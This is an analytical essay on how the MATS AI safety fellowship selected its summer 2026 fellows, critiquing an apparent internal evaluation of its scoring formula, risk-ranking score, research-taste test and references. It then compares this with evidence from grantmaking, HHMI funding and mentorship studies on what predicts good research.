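MATS's stated criteria don't show how much each one counts when hundreds of people compete for a few places. The best evidence on this is an evaluation of how MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows, which MATS (2026) apparently produced to help design its autumn selection. It consists of 31 analyses, each with a letter and a number in its title.

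The evaluation is dated 10 May 2026, names no author and was published outside MATS's main website. MATS doesn't seem to have commented on it publicly. It is probably genuine, since it draws on individual applicants' records and its round figures of 120 fellows and 100 mentors match those in MATS's *Summer 2026*. Its method notes mention a CLAUDE.md file, which programmers use to give instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI model probably did much of the analysis. The commentary contradicts the tables in several places, and the tables are safer to rely on there.

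### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

Applicants first described their background and motivation and chose one or more of five research tracks. An AI model screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. MATS then had a model grade the remaining applicants' materials and used the grades to decide who could apply to particular streams, where mentors took over the selection.

A *ranked applicant* is one whom at least one stream placed on its list of people it would take. The numbers at each stage come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*:

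| Stage | Applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached mentors' review | 804 | 40% |
| Got a test, interview or ranking from a stream | 519 | 65% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 36% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

Nearly two thirds of applicants never reached a mentor, so the central grading mattered a lot. Other analyses put the number who reached mentors at about 600 or at 1,059, apparently because they define the stage differently. The 63 ranked applicants without an offer went on a waiting list. According to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, 108 people accepted their offers, and 40 joined their first-choice stream.

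An AI model also advised mentors on whether each applicant suited each stream, but it recommended too many applications for its advice to be very informative. MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* covers 9,143 applications to individual streams. The model recommended 8,340 of them, and mentors ranked only 3% of those. Mentors also ranked six of the 803 that the model advised against.

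### The empirical track's formula

About three quarters of applicants chose the empirical track. MATS combined their grades into a single composite score:

Composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up 50% of the technical execution grade, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. Before applying the formula, MATS multiplied the research skills grade by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.60 if it was distant.

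Suppose two people apply to a stream that tests models for deception. The real composite runs from 0 to 4, but this example uses a ten-point scale to simplify the arithmetic. Both applicants get 7 for technical execution and 6 for soft skills. One is an excellent experimental physicist who gets 9 for research skills, which counts as 5.4 because her experience is in a distant field. The other gets 6 for research skills, which counts in full because it all comes from testing language models. The physicist's composite is 6.05, below the other applicant's 6.35. She would need almost one more point for technical execution to match it.

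The multiplier discounts research experience in distant fields, whatever the applicant's views. Someone who has built tests for deception and thinks the whole field is doing them wrong gets full credit for that research. The physicist loses 40% of her research grade even if she agrees with the mentor about everything. MATS was in effect measuring part of mentor fit itself, before any mentor had read the application.

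Still, the discount may keep out some unusual ideas, because people from distant fields are among the most likely to have them. Adam Shimi tried to reach linguists and sociologists with Refine but failed. If one of them had applied to MATS's empirical track, the formula would probably have counted only 60% of their research grade.

MATS chose the weights by judgment. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* compares them with weights fitted to mentors' choices among 480 applicants. The fitted weights give 57% to relevant research skills, 23% to mathematics, 15% to software engineering, 5% to soft skills and nothing to machine learning engineering. The formula MATS used gave 7% to mathematics and 17.5% to machine learning engineering.

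The evaluation mostly reports how well a measure predicts selection as an *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen selected applicant scores higher on that measure than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect prediction. An applicant counts as selected if at least one stream ranked them. The fitted weights raised the AUC from 0.674 to 0.710, a small gain with widely overlapping margins of error.

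Changing the multipliers made even less difference, at most about 0.01. But the analysis only covered values between 0.4 and 0.7 for distant experience, so it can't show whether the composite would have matched mentors' choices just as well with no discount.

MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.823 for the composite across the whole empirical track. This overstates the composite's predictive power, because people with low composites mostly couldn't reach the mentors and so couldn't be on any mentor's list. Among the 791 empirical applicants at the last stage, the AUC was 0.678.

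MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* tracks people who got past the central stage despite a low composite score. MATS advanced 14 people for excellent results on the CodeSignal programming test, and streams ranked five of them. Streams ranked none of the 14 people with the lowest composite scores among those who advanced normally.

Another 14 applicants who failed the central stage had trained with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, and streams ranked eight of them. Nanda runs his own selection process, so he may well have made most of these rankings. If so, he gave more weight to direct evidence of how they did research than to a grade based on their application.

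### The risk-ranking score

MATS gave applicants a *risk-ranking score* from 0 to 100 for how closely their ranking of AI risks matched its reference ranking. It called this the theory-of-change alignment score, a misleading name because a ranking of risks doesn't include how any piece of work would reduce them.

MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* presents the score as one way to check whether applicants are "working on AI safety for the right reasons". It divides the applicants into five groups of roughly equal size by score:

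| Group | Applicants | Average score | Share ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 449 | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second | 438 | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle | 440 | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth | 449 | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 423 | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Applicants in the highest fifth were about four times as likely to be on a stream's list as those in the lowest. Still, most applicants with a close match were not listed. Streams ranked about 64 of the 423 people in the highest fifth and about 17 from the lowest.

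The AUC was 0.646 among all applicants and 0.612 among empirical applicants at the last stage. These are 0.146 and 0.112 better than a coin toss, so roughly three quarters of the advantage remained among people whom mentors reviewed. The commentary concludes that most of the effect comes before mentors get involved, because low scorers tend not to reach them, but these figures don't really support that. The comparison is imperfect because the larger group includes every track.

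### Does this mean MATS rewards agreement?

The score is a poor test of whether applicants do better if they share MATS's opinions about which risks matter most, though they may to some extent.

Suppose the reference ordering puts loss of control over AI at the top and mass unemployment near the bottom. One applicant puts unemployment first because she has studied the arguments and concluded that people are most likely to lose power gradually, as they lose their jobs. Another puts it first after reading a few newspaper articles about layoffs. If the rest of their orderings match, they get the same low score. Priya, the applicant in the earlier example who shared the funder's fears but couldn't explain how her work would help, might score close to 100.

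Most low scorers seem quite likely to resemble the newspaper reader, since newcomers who haven't read much surely outnumber applicants with a carefully reasoned dissent. If so, mentors could reject them for knowing little about the field, without caring whether they agree with anyone.

MATS could tell these people apart because applicants also explained their top three choices. MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram, the AI-text detector that Lightcone Commons also uses, flagged 430 of the 1,977 explanations it checked. Streams ranked 5.1% of applicants with flagged explanations, compared with 9.7% of those whose explanations looked human. But these rates don't measure how good the explanations were. A direct test would check whether, among applicants with equally good explanations, those who departed from the reference ordering did worse.

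Other measures of knowledge are inconclusive. How many kinds of AI safety activity people had taken part in hardly predicted whether a stream would rank them (AUC 0.525). How long they had been involved was a slightly better predictor (AUC 0.597), though only 1,235 people gave a usable answer. Both measures are crude, because someone can take several introductory courses and remember little, or learn a lot by spending a year working through the arguments alone.

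Skill probably explains some of the early losses. The first screen removed only 10% of applicants, and the empirical track's composite score didn't include the risk-ranking score. So if applicants to that track with low risk-ranking scores often failed to reach mentors, it was mainly because they also tended to get lower grades for research, technical or soft skills.

Skill is a less convincing explanation for what happened at the last stage. In MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the risk-ranking score to the composite raised the AUC from 0.678 to 0.705. The score may add information even though the margin of error includes no improvement, because the gain is about what one would expect if the two scores were unrelated. If both follow bell curves, combining a composite with an AUC of 0.678 and an independent score with an AUC of 0.612 gives about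 0.706.

The skills in the formula therefore don't seem to explain why mentors chose more high scorers. The remaining possible explanations are knowledge of the field, motivation, other abilities that the composite missed, and agreement itself. Mentors could have favoured agreement without looking at the score, since they could have learned applicants' opinions from essays and interviews.

An AUC of 0.646 means that selectors were more likely to choose people with high scores, not that those people were better researchers. When the evaluation appeared, MATS had no ratings of the summer fellows' work. In earlier cohorts, application data predicted such ratings only weakly, according to MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*.

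In November 2025, Lermen made nearly the opposite complaint in *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, drawing on his time as a fellow in two MATS cohorts. He thought most fellows in the later cohort were very concerned about existential risk, but some seemed never to have really thought about it. He suspected that MATS was selecting too heavily on academic record, coding and machine learning experience.

Lermen suggested that applicants answer basic questions about AI risk without access to the internet or a language model, such as why something smarter than us would be very dangerous, "or why not". An informed dissenter could do well on that question and an uninformed applicant couldn't, so it would be a much better test than comparing two orderings.

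One reader replied that people can do useful work, such as building tools for researchers, without believing in existential risk. He added that senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, and preferred to let mentors decide what they want in a fellow. Another reader answered that a training programme can't control what its fellows do later, so choosing people with the right motivation is its best way to influence them. This is a good argument for asking applicants about their motives, but it doesn't justify requiring them to rank risks in a particular order.

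The evaluation nevertheless recommends keeping the ordering question as a "cheap and effective screen", and mentions a memo by Chris Ackerman that favoured stricter filtering for commitment to AI safety. If MATS had rejected everyone in the lowest fifth, it would have avoided considering about 430 people whom no stream ranked, but it would also have lost the roughly 17 whom mentors wanted. The score might help decide whose explanations to read more closely, but it shouldn't be the sole basis for selection.

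### The research-taste test

Many empirical streams had applicants take a research-taste test. In summer 2026, it used a fictional scenario about nanobots and had applicants evaluate a possible research direction. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by a writer whom MATS accepted for autumn 2026, describes a version lasting about an hour and a half, in which applicants came up with hypotheses about a fictional AI scenario and decided which follow-ups to prioritise. The writer thought it was mainly meant to test whether applicants could reason well without becoming overconfident or overweighting irrelevant details.

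MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took the summer test. Streams ranked 47% of those who exceeded expectations, 28% of those who met them, 21% of those who came near and 12% of those who fell below. MATS also marked 24 people as having cheated with AI. Their average score was as high as the top group's, but streams ranked only three of them.

Because the scenario was fictional, applicants' opinions about real AI risks shouldn't have affected their scores much. The test comes closer than anything else in the summer process to measuring independent judgment separately from agreement. Its AUC was 0.634, slightly higher than the composite's 0.624 among the same people and the risk-ranking score's 0.612 at the last stage. These differences are too small to rank the three measures, but mentors' choices were associated with research taste at least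 as clearly as with agreement.

The test and the composite were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the test also measured something that the composite missed. Adding the test to the composite raised the AUC to 0.669, though the margin of error just includes no improvement. MATS's *D4 — Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a correlation of 0.64 between the test's two halves, so a shorter version might do nearly as well.

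This evidence is limited. Streams chose whether to use the test, and mentors who wanted the results presumably paid attention to them. The people who took it were also stronger candidates on average, and streams ranked 26% of them, compared with 11% of the other empirical applicants at the last stage. Judging a research direction supplied by someone else is also only part of having an independent view. An applicant could be excellent at it and have no opinion about which problems matter most for AI safety.

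MATS now gives such a test before mentors see empirical applications. Good judgment can therefore help an applicant reach a mentor, but someone who does badly on the day may never get to explain their idea to a mentor who would have liked it.

### References from people in the field

MATS used an AI model to sort applicants' referees by where they worked. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of everyone else, the biggest gap for any type of referee. The next biggest gap was for academics in AI. Streams ranked 11.3% of applicants who had one as a referee and 7.1% of those who didn't.

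The comparison is a little unfair because "everyone else" includes 412 people with no referee in the data, many of whom had dropped out before references mattered. Excluding them raises the 7.2% to 8.9%, but the gap is still large. The association was much weaker at the last stage of the empirical track, with an AUC of 0.568.

An endorsement from inside the field may mean that the applicant has done good safety research, or only that they have met the right people. The endorsement could also be more useful to a mentor who knows the referee. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that, in an earlier cohort, having a referee from inside the field did not help predict how mentors later rated fellows once reviewers' scores were taken into account.

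Most of the successful applicants didn't have this advantage. Of the 189 ranked applicants, 140 had no referee from an AI safety organisation. But the evaluation recommends showing reviewers the type of referee more prominently, which would add to the disadvantage of people who have worked alone. A reviewer who sees only the type of referee doesn't learn what the referee thought, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund's managers asked researchers they trusted about particular ideas.

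People who had applied before also did better. Streams ranked 15.2% of them and 6.2% of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Returning applicants may have learned more about AI safety in the meantime, or about how to write an application. People who came close the first time were probably also more willing to try again.

### What different streams want

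Mentors in different areas want quite different skills. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates how each grade affected applicants' chances with three types of stream. The table below converts its results into odds, holding all other grades equal. A figure of 2 means an applicant whose grade was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between applicants, had twice the odds of being on a stream's list. A figure below 1 means a higher grade went with lower odds.

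| Grade | Interpretability | Tests for dangerous abilities | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant research skills | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Machine learning engineering | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Software engineering | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Soft skills | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Interpretability mentors strongly favoured mathematicians, while mentors working on control and oversight leaned towards good software engineers with soft skills. Each column in the analysis's table is based on about 330 applicants, of whom streams ranked at most 60, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. According to the commentary in the same analysis, control and oversight streams counted mathematics strongly against applicants, but the table shows a small positive effect.

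This creates a problem for a single central formula. Mathematics made up only 7% of the composite, so an excellent mathematician with little engineering experience could fail the central stage even if an interpretability mentor would gladly have taken them. In such cases the formula works against mentor fit, which the relevance multiplier was meant to improve.

In MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, the correlation between a stream's order of preference and the composite ranged from −0.60 to +0.88 across 25 streams. A negative correlation could mean that the mentors saw something the formula missed, possibly including a good idea. But most of these streams ranked ten people or fewer. With five people, a random order would produce a correlation of at least 0.60, positive or negative, about a third of the time.

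If mentors want different things, applying to more streams should improve an applicant's chances of finding a match. In MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?*, streams ranked 5.5% of last-stage applicants who applied to one or two streams, 18.7% of those who applied to three to five, and 26.8% of those who applied to 11 to 15. Stronger candidates also applied to more streams, and the commentary concludes that the number of streams itself matters little. But in its own model, the number of streams has a larger effect than the composite does.

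The autumn applicant who described the taste test applied to nine streams and got into one, with OpenAI's safety team. Their CV listed no machine learning experience, and they thought they had done badly on the coding test. During the interview, they got the impression that OpenAI had invited them mainly because of their essay. Applications often called for a research proposal, and the applicant advised against simply proposing a follow-up that a paper already suggests. Following that advice takes original thought, but an applicant can do it without questioning whether the mentor is working on the right problem.

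## Whether either kind of selection finds better researchers

Selectors who agree on whom they want can still pick people who go on to do ordinary work. Nobody seems to have directly compared people chosen for their own views with people chosen for fit. Studies offer some evidence about what predicts good work after admission, but their findings depend heavily on how each study measures good work.

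### How well applications predict mentors' ratings

MATS mentors rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. MATS averaged the four ratings and tested how well fellows' applications had predicted that average. For the seventh cohort, in winter 2024–25, it used a coding test, level of education and counts of the applicant's skills as predictors. For the next two cohorts, it could also use scores from human reviewers.

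MATS reports the results as R², the share of the variation in ratings that a model accounts for. An R² of 0 means the model does no better than guessing the average for everyone, and an R² of 1 means it predicts every rating exactly. If ratings typically differ from the average by 1 point, a model with an R² of 0.26 would still typically be off by about 0.86 points.

| Cohort | Fellows | R² | R² from random numbers |
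|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Eighth | 67 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Ninth | 55 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

In groups this small, even random numbers would appear to predict some of the variation in ratings. The last column gives the average R² they would produce, assuming that MATS used five measures for the seventh cohort and nine for the others. The application measures predicted the seventh cohort's ratings no better than random numbers would, and the next two cohorts' ratings modestly better.

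MATS concluded that applications explain less than 25% of the variation in every cohort, which contradicts its figures of 34% and 26%. Its overview repeats the claim next to those figures. The usual correction for chance would lower the three results to about 0%, 23% and 12%, so the conclusion may be roughly right, but MATS doesn't mention making that correction. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* also lists 37 and 58 fellows for the first two cohorts instead of 57 and 67.

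Applications probably predict later performance better than these figures suggest, because MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with later performance among all applicants. If MATS admitted the top 7% on that score alone, the correlation among fellows would fall to about 0.22, and the R² from 0.25 to 0.05, because the fellows' scores would be so alike. The same problem affects MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, which found almost no correlation between the 2026 composite score and 87 people's results on a separate take-home test.

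### A coding test that predicted admission

The clearest result concerns the CodeSignal programming test. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores with admission and then with mentors' ratings:

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with average rating | Correlation with mission alignment rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.71 | −0.11 | −0.29 |
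| Eighth | 0.70 | −0.18 | −0.33 |
| Ninth | 0.78 | 0.02 | −0.14 |

Applicants who scored high on the coding test were more likely to get in, but their mentors didn't rate them any higher than other fellows. MATS calls this finding robust and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

The data don't quite justify that, because people who got in with low coding scores usually had some other strength. If a stream took anyone with either an excellent coding score or an excellent paper, all its weaker coders would have excellent papers, so its strong coders might look no better than the rest, even if coding skill helps everyone who has it. The result does show that coding scores are a poor way to predict which of the people MATS admits will impress a mentor.

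A similar trade-off might explain why mentors in all three cohorts rated strong coders somewhat lower for mission alignment. High coding scores may have got some people in despite weaker commitment. Simon Lermen suspected something close to this when he complained about MATS's emphasis on technical experience.

MATS began using CodeSignal's programming test in winter 2023–24, when 40% of accepted fellows had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. Two mentors took most of the lower-scoring fellows. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in MATS's account of that fellowship that one of these mentors had rejected an applicant with a perfect score, but later wished that applicants had more programming experience.

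### Reviewers' scores for research independence

Human reviewers scored applicants to MATS's eighth and ninth cohorts on research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. In MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, these four scores alone gave an R² of 0.16 for 86 fellows and 0.18 for 59. An AI model's counts of the same applicants' skills gave only 0.05 and 0.06, though the counts were much simpler than the formula MATS used in 2026.

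MATS singles out research independence as looking informative in both cohorts. This is the best support in its data for selecting for independence, but it is weak. MATS didn't calculate margins of error for the individual scores, and reviewers didn't score research independence for the seventh cohort. The name also suggests that the score measures the ability to run a project without much supervision, so someone who had led a chemistry project alone might score well without having any opinion about AI risk.

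References from AI safety organisations added nothing to reviewers' scores, and fellows in the ninth cohort who had them were rated only slightly higher than the others, averaging 7.65 compared with 7.31. The nine fellows with an academic referee from a science other than AI averaged 7.90, while the 40 with an AI academic as a referee averaged 7.18. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, but MATS might take this as a mild warning against discounting experience from distant fields.

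### What mentors' ratings leave out

Even a perfect prediction of mentors' ratings wouldn't show that MATS had found people with good ideas of their own, because none of the four ratings measures whether the fellow chose an important question or spotted a flaw in the mentor's approach.

Mission alignment makes up a quarter of the average. A mentor who distinguishes it from agreement with their own agenda could give full marks for it to a fellow who thinks that agenda is a mistake. But mentors don't seem to separate the four ratings much. According to MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings across four cohorts. If the ratings were unrelated, the strongest common pattern would account for only about 25%.

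MATS attributes this to a halo effect, where a mentor's impression of a fellow on one point affects the ratings on the others. Fellows who are good at one thing may also tend to be good at the rest. But if there is a halo effect, a fellow who spends weeks arguing with the mentor could lose marks for research execution as well. Some mentors would no doubt be impressed by the arguments and raise all four ratings. Either way, mentors usually rate the fellows they chose themselves, so a mentor who selected for fit will probably reward fit.

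Fellows' Research Plans, which include a theory of change, are better evidence of their own views. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found a correlation of 0.23 between reviewers' scores for these plans and mentors' ratings in the seventh cohort, 0.11 in the eighth and 0.06 in the ninth. The correlation between reviewers' scores and whether a fellow later published anything was close to zero in all three.

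MATS therefore prefers mentors' ratings as a measure of who did well. But the weak correlations don't show which measure is wrong. Reviewers' scores could be mostly noise, or arguing for a direction and carrying out research may be different abilities. If they are different, a programme that judges itself only by mentors' ratings would never notice that it was turning away people who argue well for a direction.

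The ratings are also a poor guide to whether selection has improved. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a comment from MATS's side, says that the acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings are among several measures that have consistently risen. The selection analysis found average ratings of 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 in the sixth through ninth cohorts, with no clear improvement. The comment covers a longer period, so both could be correct. Mentors may also compare fellows with others they have supervised recently, which would keep ratings flat even if every cohort were better than the last.

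In the same comment, the writer acknowledges that the share of fellows who look like strong connectors, the type who open up new research directions, seems to have fallen, but thinks their total number has still generally risen because cohorts are bigger and MATS seeks variety among mentors.

### How the Long-Term Future Fund's early grantees did

In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere reviewed grants that the Long-Term Future Fund had made in November 2018 and April 2019, when its managers were taking more chances on individuals. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, sorted 23 grants by how they had turned out:

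| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If all six unclear cases had also succeeded, the figure would be 74%. Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40%, apparently because he counted differently. He found this disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a fund that accepted many failures in the hope of a few big successes.

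These were quick judgments. Sempere mostly searched Google and two forums, and he found that some grantees with almost no online presence had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. The grants also weren't all for research. Of the two he discussed publicly, one kept a community centre in Moscow open and the other paid Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. The videos' average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, so Sempere rated that grant more successful than expected, although he couldn't tell whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors.

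Sempere observed that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to succeed significantly more often. This supports selecting on track record, which was also the most common reason in the 20 grant explanations discussed earlier. It doesn't support selecting on mentor fit, since many of these grantees had no mentor. Sempere also warned of tradeoffs. If funders pay only people with a track record, applicants have to do the work unpaid first, and many can't afford to.

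Sempere's review could have tested selection much better. The fund's managers had published their reasons for many of the same grants, so anyone with his judgment of each grant could check whether people praised for their ideas did better than people with strong references. He shared those judgments only with some of the managers, because public criticism could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk. With only 23 grants, though, the result would have been very uncertain.

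Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done such a review, and no comparable review of the fund's later grants seems to exist. Three of the 20 grantees discussed earlier, Alex Turner, Vanessa Kosoy and Lee Sharkey, were returning MATS mentors by winter 2023–24, so people whom the fund had paid to pursue their own research were now choosing fellows for theirs. Oliver Habryka had doubted Turner's research direction but trusted how he worked. These three successes are limited evidence, though, because grantees who left the field don't appear on lists of mentors.

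### What fellowships report about their alumni

Fellowships publish more about outcomes than funders of independent researchers do. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and only 1.4% were working on making AI more capable.

Alumni who have left the field are probably less likely to answer. The true figure would be about 36% instead of 78% if none of the people who didn't reply were working on alignment, and about 90% if all of them were.

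Some MATS alumni founded organisations, including Apollo Research, Timaeus and Cadenza Labs. When MATS asked what would have happened without the fellowship, one respondent said that Apollo Research wouldn't exist. Another thought something like Timaeus's agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. Both answers are guesses, and gratitude may have led the respondents to overstate the fellowship's effect.

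Publications are easier to check. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that about three quarters of the fellows it tracked from the sixth and seventh cohorts had published at least one paper, compared with 59% from the eighth and 14% from the ninth. The later cohorts had had much less time to publish. Application data predicted who would publish with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.78, but MATS tested its models on the same fellows it had used to build them, so these figures overstate the models' accuracy. Where reviewers had scored applicants' earlier publications, that score was the strongest predictor.

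Judging researchers by how many papers they publish favours fellows who join an existing agenda. A mentor can give them a question that is ready to test, whereas someone working out an unfamiliar theory may publish nothing for years.

These reports also often include mentors' forecasts. After the winter 2023–24 fellowship, mentors thought that 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team and 16% could found a new safety organisation. These estimates are encouraging, but they don't measure what the fellows had achieved.

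These figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how much MATS improved its fellows' careers. Rocket and colleagues asked the winter 2023–24 fellows what they would otherwise have been doing, and 37% said alignment research, mostly without a mentor. Many of them might have stayed in the field anyway. In a later survey of 123 alumni, respondents most often credited MATS with connections and a stronger CV, rather than with directly improving their skills. If they are right, MATS helps fellows get hired partly by showing employers whom it selected.

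MATS could build a reasonable comparison group from its waiting list. It could spend several years following both the people on the summer 2026 list and those who received offers, paying most attention to people near the cut-off. That would show whether the fellowship helps. To find out which kind of selection works better, MATS would also need to score applicants' own ideas separately from their skills and fit, then admit some people mainly for their ideas and others mainly for their skills and fit.

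Even then, the answer could depend on very few people. A member of the MATS team wrote after the summer 2023 programme that the top one to five fellows might account for most of its impact, and that MATS would struggle to judge a fellow's impact until 3 to 12 months after the programme ended. A selection method that raises the average rating by half a point could still be worse if it misses those fellows.

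### How experts score unfamiliar proposals

Other sciences have larger samples and much longer records. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 accomplished researchers to evaluate 150 short proposals about diseases of the hormone system. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, giving 2,130 scores. Evaluators and applicants were anonymous to each other.

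A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. The researchers used these keywords to measure how far the proposal was from each evaluator's own publications. They measured its novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in a published medical paper. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 33 were new, its novelty would be 50%.

Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own research. The difference between the closest and the most distant proposals was 1.1 points, which is large when scores typically varied by 1.7 points after adjusting for the proposal and the evaluator. Very novel proposals also scored lower, by a similar amount, though a little novelty raised scores.

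Boudreau and colleagues think that experts close to a proposal's topic notice more flaws, and that evaluators misjudge very novel ideas by applying what they know about familiar ones. But they acknowledge that highly novel proposals might be worse on average. The experiment deliberately did not measure how good the proposals were, so it can't show that the evaluators rejected future breakthroughs.

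Experts' harshness towards research close to their own probably carries over to AI safety, because it comes from how they read proposals. When a grantmaker asks three interpretability researchers about an interpretability proposal, their doubts may partly reflect how easily they can see its problems. The closest experts still seem worth asking, since Boudreau and colleagues found signs that they ranked the best proposals more meaningfully than a large, less expert group did. A funder could ask them to compare several proposals in their own field, so that the same harshness applies to every proposal.

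The novelty result is harder to apply to AI safety. Unusual keyword pairs don't show that a fellow has independent views, since a very novel idea can come entirely from the mentor. AI safety funders also usually know who the applicant is and can consider how they work, as Habryka did with Turner.

### Choosing people and giving them time

A funder who can't judge a new idea can choose a person and let them decide what to work on. In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and told him to drop the third, which aimed to change specific genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting work.

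*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tells this story but warns that it might be atypical, and tests the general idea with a much larger group. It compares 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still depended mostly on NIH grants. The institute funds "people, not projects", usually for five years at first. Its first review is fairly lenient, it gives detailed feedback, and anyone it drops gets two more years of money. The NIH grants typically lasted three years and paid for specific projects.

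After adjusting for scientists' earlier records, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that the appointment led to 39% more papers, and about 97% more papers among the most cited 1%. The appointed scientists also had 35% more flops, papers that did worse than anything they had published before. More flops would be less likely if the jury had only picked rising stars, so the increase suggests that the scientists took bigger risks.

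The institute didn't choose scientists at random, though, and its jury may have been good at spotting those who were about to do something important. The institute also gave them a lot of money, and per dollar they published no more papers than the scientists with NIH grants. The study can't separate the effect of freedom from that of money or good feedback.

The more serious problem for AI safety is that these researchers were already established. They had finished their degrees about ten years earlier and had published 33 papers on average. The jury looked for an independent research agenda and a major paper without a mentor's name on it, so it selected people who had already shown that their own ideas worked. This is good evidence for programmes like the MATS Residency, or for the "sort of tenure" that Evan Hubinger wanted to give proven researchers, but it is very little evidence on whether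 a funder should trust someone six months into the field.

The timing of an evaluation may matter even for newcomers. The two groups' results were similar for about three years and began to diverge only after four or five. A funder that gives someone a year to pursue an unusual idea and then compares them with a fellow on an established agenda could easily conclude that the fellow was the better choice. Sempere's review, which came two to three years after the grants, may also have been too early to judge the most ambitious ones.

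### Leaving the mentor's topics

The Howard Hughes scientists had trained under mentors before they developed their own agendas. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) studied the outcomes of that sequence across whole careers in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*. They followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics from 1960 to 2017.

Good mentors attract good students, so one study grouped mentors who matched on 11 measures, including citations, productivity and number of students. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. Students who had trained with that mentor before the prize had about twice the odds of eventually winning one as students of the other mentors in the group.

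Protégés also did better if they studied different topics from their mentors and wrote a smaller share of their papers with them. The regression table implies that each extra 10 percentage points of papers written with the mentor went with about 24% lower odds of winning a prize, though a number in the text implies only about 14% lower odds. Ma and colleagues conclude that protégés need intellectual independence to get the most from a mentor.

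Part of this pattern may be a side effect of success. Suppose a scientist writes ten papers with a mentor and ten without. If she does well and publishes another 80 without the mentor, the share written with the mentor falls from half to 10%, even if her thinking is no more independent. The regression controls for citations and number of co-authors, but not for the total number of papers. Successful scientists may also get the money and staff to move into new topics.

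The study suggests that newcomers should learn from a good mentor and then leave the mentor's topics, which is somewhere between the two kinds of selection. Everyone in it had a mentor, so it can't show that newcomers do better by starting alone or arriving with their own agenda. Its findings fit MATS's hope that people will develop their views during the research, but a MATS fellowship is far shorter than a PhD, so fellows have much less time to learn what a mentor knows before working independently.

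Early results were misleading here too. For about ten years after graduation, protégés of the future prizewinners averaged fewer citations a year than the other protégés (28 against 37), but then they overtook them. A selector who compared the two groups after five years would have preferred the mentors whose protégés were later overtaken.

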